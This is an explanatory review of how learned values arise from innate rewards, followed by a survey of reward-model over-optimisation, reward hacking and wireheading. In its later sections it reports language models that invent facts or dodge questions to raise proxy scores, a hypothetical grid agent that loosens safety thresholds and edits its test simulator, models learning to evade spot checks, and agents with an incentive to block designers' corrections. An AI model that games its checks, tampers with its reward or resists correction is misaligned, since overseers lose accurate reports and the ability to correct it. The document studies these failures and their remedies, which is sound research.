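In 2007, Burke, Franz and colleagues reported a similar experiment with useful controls in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*. (This is a different Burke from the one who studied the time between rewards.) They taught rats that a cue came with flavoured sugar pellets. One group then ate the pellets in their home cages and immediately received an injection of lithium chloride. After two or three sessions, they refused the pellets. The other group received the same injections but ate the pellets on different days.

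The experimenters then took the food cup out of the test chamber and gave the rats two things to pull or press. One produced the food cue for a second, and the other produced a control cue for a second. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats worked more for the food cue, and the aversion to the pellets made no significant difference. There were only 11 rats and the preference for the food cue was barely statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate effect of the aversion. Twelve other rats, which served as controls in a surgical experiment, gave the same result.

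Another of the team's experiments makes it less likely that the rats simply failed to connect sickness in the home cage with pellets in the test chamber. Five rats learned that one light meant, for example, banana pellets and another meant grape pellets. They liked both flavours equally. The experimenters then played a new sound with the grape light but delivered banana pellets. The rats had expected something just as good, so the reward prediction error was about zero and the sound should have gained no value. But the flavour surprised them, and they learned that the sound meant banana.

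The rats worked for this sound too. But in a 2008 companion study, rats with intact brains stopped working for such a sound altogether once the experimenters devalued the pellets. So rats can take a food's new worth into account in this kind of test. They keep working for an ordinary cue because it has a stored value as well as a link to a particular food.

Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex worked normally to get an ordinary cue, but not to get one that only identified a flavour. Rats with damage to the amygdala didn't work to get the ordinary cue at all, although they had learned as well as other rats that it came with food.

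These results differ from those of Sharpe and colleagues, whose rats would not press a lever for a sound that predicted food only through a second sound. The banana sound came directly with the food, which may explain the difference, but five rats are too few to be sure.

### How long the effect lasts

Burke and colleagues tested the devalued cue on only three days, but experiments with drugs have run longer. Di Ciano and Everitt found in 2004 that rats would still work for a cue associated with a drug, without receiving the drug, after 59 days of occasional testing. The drug had not been devalued, however, so the result does not show that rats would keep working for the cue if the drug had become unpleasant.

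Animals' responses to cues further removed from an innate reward may be less affected when the reward loses its value. In a 1980 study by Robert Rescorla that Rigoli discusses, animals learned that a light came before food, and then that a tone came before the light. After the experimenters devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the light but continued to respond to the tone. The tone had gained its value from the light before the food was devalued, and nothing had changed the tone's value since. Similarly, when rats had seen a light many times without the shock it used to predict, they stopped fearing the light but still feared the tone that had come before it. Researchers have not yet tested whether an animal will work to hear such a tone after the food has been devalued.

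Rigoli concludes from these experiments that cues can become rewarding in themselves, so learning can add to the rewards an animal is born with. A plausible evolutionary reason is that working out how every action leads to food or safety would take too much computation. It therefore helps to treat money, for instance, as worth having regardless of how one later uses it.

A more modest interpretation, based on temporal-difference learning, is that an outdated cue value would be enough to explain why the rat works for the cue at first and later stops. Suppose the cue has a value of 1 when the food becomes repellent. The cue is absent while the rat is getting sick, so its value stays at 1. In the test, the cue appears without food, and the first showing produces a prediction error of −1. If the learning rate is 0.1, the value falls to 0.9 after one showing, about 0.35 after ten and less than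 0.01 after fifty.

Rigoli anticipates the objection that a stored value cannot be part of the reward function, and considers it too strict. Rigoli argues that if the reward function can be learned at all, stored values must be able to enter it. But Rigoli also accepts that a conditioned reinforcer gradually loses its power when no innate reward follows, as we would expect if its value were a forecast of that reward. The experiments therefore give good evidence that a learned value can influence behavior for a while without innate reward. To show that the cue had become an end in a stronger sense, researchers would need to find that it kept its power through hundreds of presentations without food.

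A cue that no longer affects behavior may not have lost its value permanently. Animals that have stopped responding to a cue often start again in a different chamber or after some time. It is still unknown whether animals that have stopped working to obtain a cue also start again under these conditions.

### Values learned from other people

Some human goals may never have come with an innate reward. Rigoli describes a 2008 study by Greer and Singer-Dudek in which children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer. At first, the discs didn't improve their performance. After the children watched other children receive discs, they did better when they could earn discs themselves. Rigoli considers this type of experiment the best evidence so far that people can adopt an end simply by seeing others pursue it. Still, wanting what other children get may itself be an innate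 social motive.

Millidge argued in 2023 that most human values come from other people, as concepts that a person learns mainly through language. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A child's cortex learns to predict speech, much as a language model does.
2. Adults often talk about right and wrong, so the child's world model forms clear concepts of values.
3. Praise, blame and association with words such as "good" lead a learned reward model to attach value to these concepts.
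4. The person can then plan by asking "What should I do?", and the world model supplies an answer based largely on the surrounding culture.

Millidge thinks these values are only loosely tied to innate drives and can guide behaviour independently of them. Hunger and cold produce strong innate signals, but a well-fed person choosing a career receives few, which leaves room for culture to shape the choice. Because the cortex also sends signals to dopamine-releasing regions, Millidge suggests the cortex can create something like new primary rewards and use them to train the rest of the brain.

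The theory explains well why people sometimes change their values after a conversation or a book, without any change in their bodily rewards. It also explains why people who agree on one political issue often agree on logically unrelated ones. Hearing two ideas together brings them closer in the world model, and value spreads from one to the other. Millidge calls the account highly speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

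One commenter objected that evolution also had to make people reproduce, so it probably gave them drives, such as status-seeking, that stay active after they have eaten well. Millidge agreed that status is a primary reward but replied that culture determines how people get it, so a monk may gain respect by giving away money and a banker by making it. The commenter also suspected that ideas motivate people through deeper drives, for example by directing a person's compassion into building a movement. Millidge answered that any motivation to pursue an outside goal has to work this way.

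These replies make the disagreement much smaller. Culture supplies much of the content of a goal, while innate drives supply at least some of the motivation. But a value that regularly earns respect is still being rewarded. Better evidence for Millidge's claim that the connection is loose would come from people who kept a value after it stopped earning them anything, such as emigrants who follow the food rules of their childhood religion where nobody knows or cares. Rigoli cites many studies finding that people form their ethical values when young and mostly keep them. This fits Millidge's view, but most adults still live among people who approve of those values.

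### Byrnes on the origin of desires

Byrnes holds that all human desires derive from innate circuits, directly or indirectly. Hunger leads directly to a desire for food. No innate circuit responds to debt, but a person can come to want to pay off a debt because thinking about it has led to worry and thinking about being free of it has led to relief. The claim is about where desires come from, so it is compatible with the value function acting first nearly all the time, and with a desire continuing after its reward has stopped, until learning corrects it.

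Byrnes's view is hard to refute. If someone gives anonymously to strangers and gains nothing, a defender can propose an innate drive for compassion or for imagined approval. Checking whether a particular desire depends on an innate drive should become easier as neuroscientists identify more of the circuits that produce social rewards. Until then, the claim that every desire has an innate source is partly a prediction about what they will find.

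The neuroscientist Read Montague has proposed that humans are distinctive in being able to treat almost anything as a source of reward. One defender of the idea suggests that when a person values freedom, the concept itself may trigger dopamine. A critic replied that a brain able to reward itself with its own ideas would soon do little else, unless its evaluator stayed tied to survival or to social motives. The defender expects real rewards to prevent this. A hunter who daydreams about meat instead of hunting is still hungry afterward, and learns that the daydream was not worth much. If that is right, abstract values can drift from innate rewards, but only as far as a person's basic needs are still met.

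### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory distinguishes what trains a value from what the value is about. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a researcher, gives the example of a friend's smile in its summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*. The smile activates a person's reward system, and learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. The result is a "friendship-shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active when the friend is nearby.

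On this theory, the person wants to spend time with the friend, and the decision to do so need not involve reward. Suppose someone offers a pill that produces the same reward signal as the friend's smile. A person who valued reward itself should be happy to take the pill and stay at home, but one whose friendship-shard concerns the friend may refuse it, even though reward created that shard.

This is compatible with Byrnes's claim about origins, since the reward in the example could be innate. The example doesn't show how long the influence would last if the friend stopped smiling, because disappointment can weaken the same thoughts that reward strengthened. Millidge thinks the most important shards are habits of thought, and that these often survive after a person gives up the values behind them. For example, someone who has left a strict church may still feel obliged to justify every small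 luxury.

### A separate evaluator or part of the world model

Byrnes treats the value function as separate from the world model. In a debate with him, another writer argued that values are part of what the brain models. On this view, the value of something is a hidden quantity that the brain estimates from reward, much as it uses light reaching the eye as evidence about objects.

The two designs handle drugs differently. Suppose heroin produces a reward signal of 10, and set aside its later harm. A value function trained by temporal-difference learning would move towards 10 with repeated use, because the formula has no term for why the reward occurred. A brain that infers value could take the cause into account. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.95 to the drug having acted directly on the reward circuits, which would make the experience worth 0, and 0.05 to the experience really being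 worth 10. Its estimate would then be 0.5, even though the signal stays strong.

Byrnes asked how the brain would know which of the many quantities in its world model should control decisions. He accepted that adults have a concept of their own values, but said that this concept is no more their value function than their mental image of an arm is the arm. The other writer guessed that evolution had built in some structure to identify the right quantity, but didn't know what it was. The writer also conceded that people sometimes act against their values and know it at the time. If so, the brain's estimate of what is valuable can't be what directly controls decisions.

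The concession supports Byrnes's account of how people choose, but the inferred quantity may still explain how they judge their choices. A smoker can light a cigarette and sincerely say that smoking isn't worth it. The smoker's brain could have both a trained value function that makes the cigarette attractive and a model of what is worth wanting that counts against smoking it.

### A hunger strike

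In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners in Northern Ireland starved to death while demanding the treatment of political prisoners. Hunger is among the strongest innate signals, so their refusal to eat looks like a clear case of learned values acting against one. The theories explain it differently and suggest different ways in which a striker's resolve might weaken:

| View | Why the striker refuses food | What should weaken the refusal |
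|---|---|---|
| Millidge | Refusing fits learned concepts such as duty and loyalty | Extreme hunger, or an argument that changes the concepts |
| Byrnes | The expected shame of giving in, or pride in holding out, outweighs hunger | Losing the respect of admired people |
| Shard theory | The prison and fellow prisoners activate influences that past rewards created | Moving to surroundings that do not activate them |
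| Value as an inferred quantity | The relief of eating is poor evidence of what matters | Evidence that the cause is mistaken |

The deaths fit poorly with one part of Millidge's account, which predicts that cultural roles lose their influence when they threaten basic needs. They fit Byrnes's account if social rewards can be strong enough. The prisoners had one another's support and a large following outside, and one of them, Bobby Sands, won election to the British Parliament during the strike. Given this support, we can't rule out that one innate drive, working through learned concepts, overrode another.

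A person who fasted in secret would be a better test, but not a decisive one, because imagined admiration might activate innate circuits, much as a remembered joke does in Byrnes's account of laughter. A hunger strike therefore shows that learned values can overcome a particular innate signal, but not that they can overcome all of them together.

### Drug addiction

Most people who have never taken heroin avoid it, even though it would probably give them a powerful reward. One commenter concluded that a person's reward circuits don't contain enough information to identify the person's values, because the aversion to heroin comes from a lifetime of learning. Another replied that the learned evaluator can explain the avoidance by itself, because people who imagine taking heroin also imagine withdrawal, poverty and stealing to pay for the next dose, and the evaluator scores those too. In either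 case, the learned evaluator prevents the innate reward signal from occurring, so it hasn't had to compete with that signal directly.

In advanced addiction, people may want a drug intensely but enjoy it little. Rigoli takes this distinction between wanting and liking from the theory of incentive sensitisation. The wanting seems to persist without the pleasure that first encouraged it. But drugs are unusual because they can also increase dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, which makes animals work harder for cues, so the drug interferes with the teaching signal itself. Dependent users may also take the drug to relieve withdrawal, which is an innate punishment. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary learned value can survive without any support.

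Relapse after withdrawal has passed is better evidence. Most people who give up an addictive drug start again within a year, and places or objects associated with the drug can bring the craving back even though the drug hasn't recently reinforced it. This doesn't necessarily mean that the learned value maintains itself, because a value function is updated only by situations the person encounters. Someone who moves to another town to quit may never pass their old dealer's street, so nothing corrects the value attached to it, and they can feel a craving on their first visit home after years without one.

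## How planning exploits errors in rewards and learned evaluations

Someone who never goes back to their old dealer's street keeps an outdated value for it. A planner often relies on untested values, because it scores many situations that the agent has only imagined. It then picks the plan with the highest score, which may be high because the plan is good, because the evaluator overrates it, or both. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to find one that the evaluator badly overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point about reward models for language models, which can be accurate on average and still fail because optimisation concentrates on the answers they greatly overrate.

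### The best of 1,000 plans

Suppose the true values of plans are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator scores each plan by adding an independent error with the same distribution to its true value. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

The largest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. The plans' scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the highest of 10 scores averages about 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.2. True value and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average each makes up half of the highest score, and that plan's true value is about 1.1. With 1,000 plans, the highest score averages about 4.6 and the plan's true value about 2.3.

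The evaluator in this example has no overall bias, since its errors average to zero across all plans. The bias comes from selection. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for means of zero is

E[ V | score = s ] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

where V is the true value and X the error. If the error's standard deviation is 2, only a fifth of the winning score is real. If the plans are nearly identical, so that their true values have a standard deviation of 0.1 while the error's is still 1, the real share is 1%. This may be why the robot value functions described earlier could not rank seven similar grips.

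With normal errors, a longer search is disappointing but still worthwhile, because the winning plan's average true value rises from 1.1 to 2.3. Errors can reverse this if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. Among 1,000 plans, the largest error is typically near 40, while the best true value is only about 3. The planner therefore selects almost entirely for error, and the winning plan's true value averages about 0.08. With 100,000 plans, it averages about 0.008. Under normal errors, the same increase in search would have raised it from 2.3 to 3.1.

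*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the score threshold rises, the average true value of the plans that pass it approaches that of plans chosen at random. If the error is independent but its tail is light enough, and true value has no upper limit, this average grows without limit instead.

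Kwa and colleagues also checked two reward models for language. The larger model's scores for 16,000 passages written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found nothing much higher than 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. These results suggest light tails, although the tests measured scores rather than errors. Kwa and colleagues think that errors in practice probably depend on true value, so their reassuring theorem may not apply.

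### Measurements on reward models

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true value of each answer, and asking people would take too many judgements. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

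The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For the best of n answers, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original models, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance.

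Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, because the gold score would keep rising if all the errors were of that kind. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ from those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may usually be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

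*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a small example in which optimising a proxy score first improves a model's answers and then, as optimisation gets stronger, makes them worse. The model gives one of three answers, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy score is 0.6 times acceptability plus a spurious part. If the spurious part is 0.4 for the rare third answer and 0 for the others, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Training multiplies each probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. At λ = 0.1, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.82, because the model mostly shifts from the second answer to the first. At λ = 0.02, the model gives the third answer 86% of the time, and average acceptability drops to 0.47.

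The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. The quality of these models' answers, as judged by GPT-4, fitted a formula that Gao and colleagues had previously fitted to reinforcement learning.

More recent experiments show which errors a model learns to exploit. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama language models against a proxy reward model from one of the same two families. The two proxies had learned from the same pool of comparisons and were equally accurate, at about 80%. Two larger reward models supplied the gold score. After 600 training steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The gold score levelled off without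 collapsing, which the researchers attribute to a penalty for moving away from the original model. Gao and colleagues used no such penalty in most of their runs.

Training amplified the errors that raised a model's score, and these differed between the two proxies. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details, and models trained against it invented facts about non-existent studies, laws and novels in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95%. Models trained against the Llama proxy left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, often explaining how to look the answer up instead. Neither proxy penalised agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, but neither gave extra reward for it, and this behaviour did not increase.

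Collecting more comparisons helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They found that the best achievable gold score grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. If data is the limit, doubling the gain means multiplying log M by four. Ignoring constants, a developer who has 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. The formula also implies that K should grow only with log M, because optimising further than the data supports risks exploiting the proxy.

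The proof assumes that the answers' true rewards are independent and normal. The formula fitted the experiments well, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation when labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, however, log M fitted almost as well as its square root. A gold model again stood in for people, so the experiments left out the errors that people make when judging answers.

### Errors in the world model

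The evaluator scores what the world model predicts, so a plan can also score highest because the prediction is wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while trying to dry their hair. Their evaluator correctly scores dry hair as good, but their world model wrongly predicts that pulling the trigger will dry it.

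Millidge points out that a planner would exploit errors in its world model even if it had a perfect evaluator. Suppose a game agent's world model is accurate except that it predicts the agent can walk through one wall in fifty. A random route rarely meets one of these walls, but a planner looking for the shortest route to a diamond will often choose a route through one. Small errors also accumulate over a long plan. If each predicted step is right with probability 0.99, and one mistake spoils everything after it, a 16-step prediction is right 85% of the time and a 200-step prediction only 13%.

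Errors in the world model and errors in the evaluator are corrected by different evidence. An agent that walks into a wall immediately learns that its prediction was wrong, whether or not any reward follows. An evaluator's mistake can be detected only from a real reward or a new human judgement, and a language model trained against a frozen reward model receives neither. Developers can tell the two errors apart by carrying out a plan in a safe setting. The world model was wrong if the result differs from the prediction, and the evaluator was wrong if the result matches the prediction but people dislike it.

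DreamerV3 can correct wrong predictions and wrong evaluations by acting in the actual environment, which Dreamer 4 could not do by practicing in imagination. Frequent replanning, as in LeCun's design, limits how far an agent can follow a wrong prediction but does not help with a wrong evaluation.

In an agent that learns from its own actions, underestimates can last longer than overestimates. The agent tries plans it overrates and can correct the error from the results, but it avoids plans it underrates and so gets no results to learn from. Millidge describes an agent that fails so often early in training that its reward model learns to rate everything as bad, and the agent then stops trying actions that would have worked.

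### Incoherent behaviour or a different goal

Millidge hopes that over-exploiting a reward model is self-limiting. If a planner finds plans that fit only the noise in its reward model, Millidge expects it to act incoherently rather than competently pursue an alien goal. An agent's effective power would then be limited by how well its reward model generalises.

One commenter replied that a planner that chooses optimally for any utility function behaves coherently, even if the function is not what its designers wanted. For example, a broken evaluator might come to depend directly on its sensor readings, and an agent that controlled those readings would have a stable goal. A function with enough sudden jumps might make an agent behave erratically, but the commenter saw no reason to expect this in general.

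The experiments on language models support the reply, at least when the evaluator is frozen. A frozen evaluator's errors stay the same, so whatever exploits them once will work again. The models that Wang and colleagues trained consistently invented facts or avoided questions. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case that partly supports each side. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, and the language model consistently apologised to raise its score. But training then collapsed, and a model that only apologises is useless but hardly dangerous.

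*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a more capable agent, which writes and runs software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for keeping outages few and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both steps are competent ways to increase its reward, but together they risk a huge blackout. An agent that acted at random would probably never get its code accepted.

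A safe objective provably must contain a minimum amount of information about the designers' preferences. This minimum is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by 1/p, where p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. If p is one in a million, designers would have to communicate enough information to pick out about a million safe outcomes, because they don't know in advance which ones will be possible.

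The proof assumes that the agent knows its environment, that it maximises an objective fixed in advance, and that the worth of one outcome gives no information about the worth of any other. A second theorem lets outcomes within known groups share the same worth, but real evaluators generalise more flexibly. The theorems therefore show how a coherent catastrophe could happen, but not how likely one is with a learned evaluator. Millidge's limit seems right for an agent's success at the intended goal, but the agent could still be good at reaching the outcomes its evaluator favours.

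### Controlling the signal

The grid agent improved its test results by changing the simulator rather than the grid. Marklund and colleagues compare this to recent reports of coding agents that altered the tests meant to check their work. Researchers call the extreme form of this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to activate a wire that stimulated their brains' pleasure centres.

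*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) analyses idealised agents, similar to AIXI, that can rewrite their own inputs. A "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's senses and changes the agent's observations in any way the agent chooses. For an agent that receives reward as part of its observations, the obvious choice is to program the box to always show the maximum reward of 1.

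Suppose the agent believes that the box exists with probability P, and expects an average reward of r̄ if it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. If it ignores the box, it can expect at most P r̄ + (1 − P). The first number is larger when

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work therefore uses the box once it is more than 67% sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is 91%.

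Ring and Orseau argue that agents that seek a particular observation or try to predict their observations correctly would also use the box. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not use it constantly, because it learns little from data it programmed itself. They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one that aims only to preserve its own code, because it can keep its perfect reward only while it exists.

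Most of these results are supported by arguments, not complete proofs. The arguments assume agents that have unlimited computing power and have already learned enough about their surroundings to expect a delusion box. The results therefore show what the objective favours, but a real learning agent might never discover the box.

Hibbard proposed computing utility from the learned world model partly to remove this incentive. In one of his examples, a switch visible to the agent keeps its position for four steps and then moves to a random one. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches the switch, it predicts correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it feeds itself false readings, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. Its utility depends on the actual switch, which it needs accurate readings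 to predict, so it does not falsify them.

Hibbard demonstrates this for two small examples and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. The incentive to keep watching comes from the randomness. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world gains nothing from further observation. The approach also needs the learned model to contain the right structure and the agent to identify it correctly, and an ontology shift can disrupt this.

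In a second result, Hibbard proves that an agent able to rewrite its own utility function won't do so, because it judges the rewrite by its current one. Similarly, someone who loves their children would refuse a pill that made them love only paperclips, however happy they would be afterwards. The proof assumes that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only if the change is a strict improvement.

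Tom Everitt and colleagues keep the true goal and the signal apart in a formal model:

r = d( u*(s) )

Here u* is the true utility function, which the agent doesn't know, s is the state of the world, and d is whatever the agent has done to the signal before it becomes the reward r. The agent tries to maximise u* and uses r as evidence about it. Suppose that honest work leads to a state worth 0.6 and produces a reward of 0.6, while tampering always produces a reward of 1. An ordinary reward-seeking agent tampers. An agent that tries to maximise u* and knows that tampering always produces a 1 learns nothing about u* from that reward. If it already expected the tampered state to be worth 0.3, it chooses honest work.

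If the agent trusted every reward signal, though, it would conclude that tampering had led to a state worth 1. To prevent this, the researchers allow only actions for which the agent's predicted reward matches its beliefs about utility, and they show that this removes the incentive to tamper. The designers don't have to list forbidden actions, but the result depends on the agent's beliefs being accurate and on the designers enforcing the restriction. This resembles the suggestion that a brain could discount heroin's reward signal because it knows where the signal came from.

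### Remedies and their costs

**Uncertainty penalties.** Designers can train several evaluators and subtract a penalty from a plan's score when the evaluators' scores differ. Averaging the scores helps even without a penalty if the evaluators' errors are independent. In the normal example, averaging four evaluators raises the true value of the top-scoring plan among 1,000 from 2.3 to 2.9, out of a possible 3.2. If all four have the same errors, the true value stays at 2.3, and the penalty doesn't help either because their scores never differ. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that reward models built on the same pretrained model have similar errors.

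A penalty can also rule out good plans just because they are unfamiliar. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a standard method that optimizes for performance under the worst plausible reward model. The method's best gold score was lower than that of ordinary training.

Developers often keep a trained model close to the original by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence between them from the reward. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. *PIRA* (2025) notes that such limits often leave some of a model's potential unused. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some limited amount of optimisation is better than acting without information, however little the designers can communicate. They prove only that a suitable objective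 and limit exist, so designers still have to find them.

Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty can fail to stop a model from exploiting reward errors when those errors are heavy-tailed. If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², a model could behave like the original model 99.9% of the time and otherwise choose an output with an error above 10,000. This would raise its average score by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the original model would be only about 0.01. With normally distributed errors, the same change would produce a divergence of about 50,000, because the original model would almost never produce such outputs.

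Millidge also mentions quantilisation, which means choosing at random from, say, the top 10% of plans. However high a plan scores, it is then at most ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be if all plans were equally likely. In the normal example, a plan chosen this way is worth about 1.2 on average, roughly half as much as the best of 1,000.

Developers can retrain the evaluator on human judgements of the new kinds of answer that optimisation produces. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β d log k to the gold score. They assumed that α and β stay constant across rounds, and did not test the prediction. The extra rounds would not reduce the ordinary selection of noise described in the normal-distribution example.

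Wang and colleagues checked randomly chosen answers during training. They replaced each checked answer's proxy score with its gold score and penalized the model if the proxy score was too far above the gold score. Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones with the same expected penalty. Raising the share of checked answers from 2% to 20% improved the model's win rate by about 4 percentage points. A run of 600 steps produced about 307,000 answers, so the higher rate required over 60,000 checks, which would be expensive if people did them. Checking only suspicious answers was no more efficient per check, and early evidence suggested that models learned to stay just below the threshold for being checked.

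**Evaluators the planner cannot edit.** Designers can run the evaluator on a separate machine, keep test files read-only, and deny the agent access to the records of its reward. These measures would have stopped the grid agent from editing its simulator, but not from loosening the thresholds, because that exploited a flaw in the objective. They also do not protect the sensors that supply the evaluator, so an agent could still cover the camera.

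Making an evaluator harder for an agent to tamper with also makes it harder for designers to correct. They need some way to change an evaluator that turns out to be wrong, and the agent might find a way to use it too. An agent like Hibbard's, which judges every future by its present utility function, would have no incentive to rewrite that function, but it might have an incentive to stop its designers from doing so.

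## What to keep hardwired and how long to keep correcting the rest

Designers must choose which parts of an agent's evaluation to hardwire and how long those parts should keep training the rest.

At least one of an animal's evaluators has to be innate. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that learning needs some way to evaluate whether a change in behaviour was an improvement. If an animal learned that evaluator too, it would need another evaluator to train it, and so on in an infinite regress.

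### Fixed and learned evaluation compared

| | Fixed function | Learned function |
|---|---|---|
| Works from birth | Yes | Only after some experience |
| Dangers that an individual meets only once | Covers those that killed many ancestors, or that designers foresaw | Covers them only by generalising from other experience |
| Data needed | None during life | Examples or rewards for each agent |
| Goals it can express | Those that nerves, sensors or a checking program can register | Anything the world model represents |
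| Inspection | In a machine, a short piece of code | Up to billions of numbers without labels |
| Stability | Changes only with the body or the code | Changes with experience and with the world model |

A mouse that a hawk catches cannot learn from the experience. The innate circuit that makes mice run from expanding dark shapes exists because many earlier mice died, so this fixed function also needed a lot of data, spread over generations. Designers who write a fixed function need foresight instead of that data.

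Readable code can also mislead. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The two are the same in practice, because either penalty applies only when someone detects the lie, but the first sounds much better. Learned functions are harder still to inspect. Byrnes argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that even if people could understand any single entry in a learned model, there would be millions of entries, and they would keep changing while the system ran. A company that kept pausing its system to check them would fall behind one that didn't.

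### Simulated evolution of rewards

Engineers usually write an artificial agent's reward function, while theories of animal motivation tend to leave the origin of rewards to evolution. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that a full theory of goals would have to explain how evolution produces them. Researchers have tried to explain this on a small scale by evolving simulated animals.

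In an early example, *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) simulated animals that each inherited two neural networks. One chose actions, and the other evaluated the results to train the first. Populations that combined evolution with learning survived better than those with only one. Batali and Grundy note that the evaluating network's task was easy because its inputs included the animal's health and energy, which also determined which animals died and which reproduced.

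Batali and Grundy built three abstract worlds, each with 16 states and four actions, in which agents were given no information about which features affected their fitness. In some simulations, the agents still evolved evaluators accurate enough for learning to improve their behaviour. These evaluators contained systematic distortions, some of which made the behaviour more adaptive than accurate evaluators would have.

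Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked directly which primary reward evolution would select. They define the best reward function as

r* = argmax E[ F(h) ]

where h is the life history of an agent that learns from reward function r in a randomly chosen environment, F is the fitness of that history, and argmax picks the r with the highest expected fitness.

In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differed from life to life. Fitness rose by 1 for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one was:

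| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one gave less reward for being hungry and thirsty than for being only hungry. A difference of 0.04 worked best. Some functions made agents drink far more often, but those agents didn't eat enough. The reward function encoded the importance of water, which held in every life, and each agent's value function learned where the water was.

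A second experiment put the food in closed boxes. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes it more fully. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function penalized a hungry agent less just after it opened a box (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Agents with this function played with the empty boxes and could eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with a purely fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

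Evolution could instead have given the agents a high starting value for opening boxes, but learning would have lowered it during the 10,000 steps without food, before it became useful. This suggests that designers can hardwire a preference as a reward if it has to survive long periods of contrary experience, and as a starting value if experience should overrule it.

In a third experiment, worms appeared one at a time at the ends of three corridors, never in the same corridor twice in a row. The agent planned with a learned world model that wrongly predicted worms where the agent had found them before. When rewarded only for eating, the agent got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate 61. With the best reward function, which mostly rewarded actions the agent had not tried recently, the agent ate 409.

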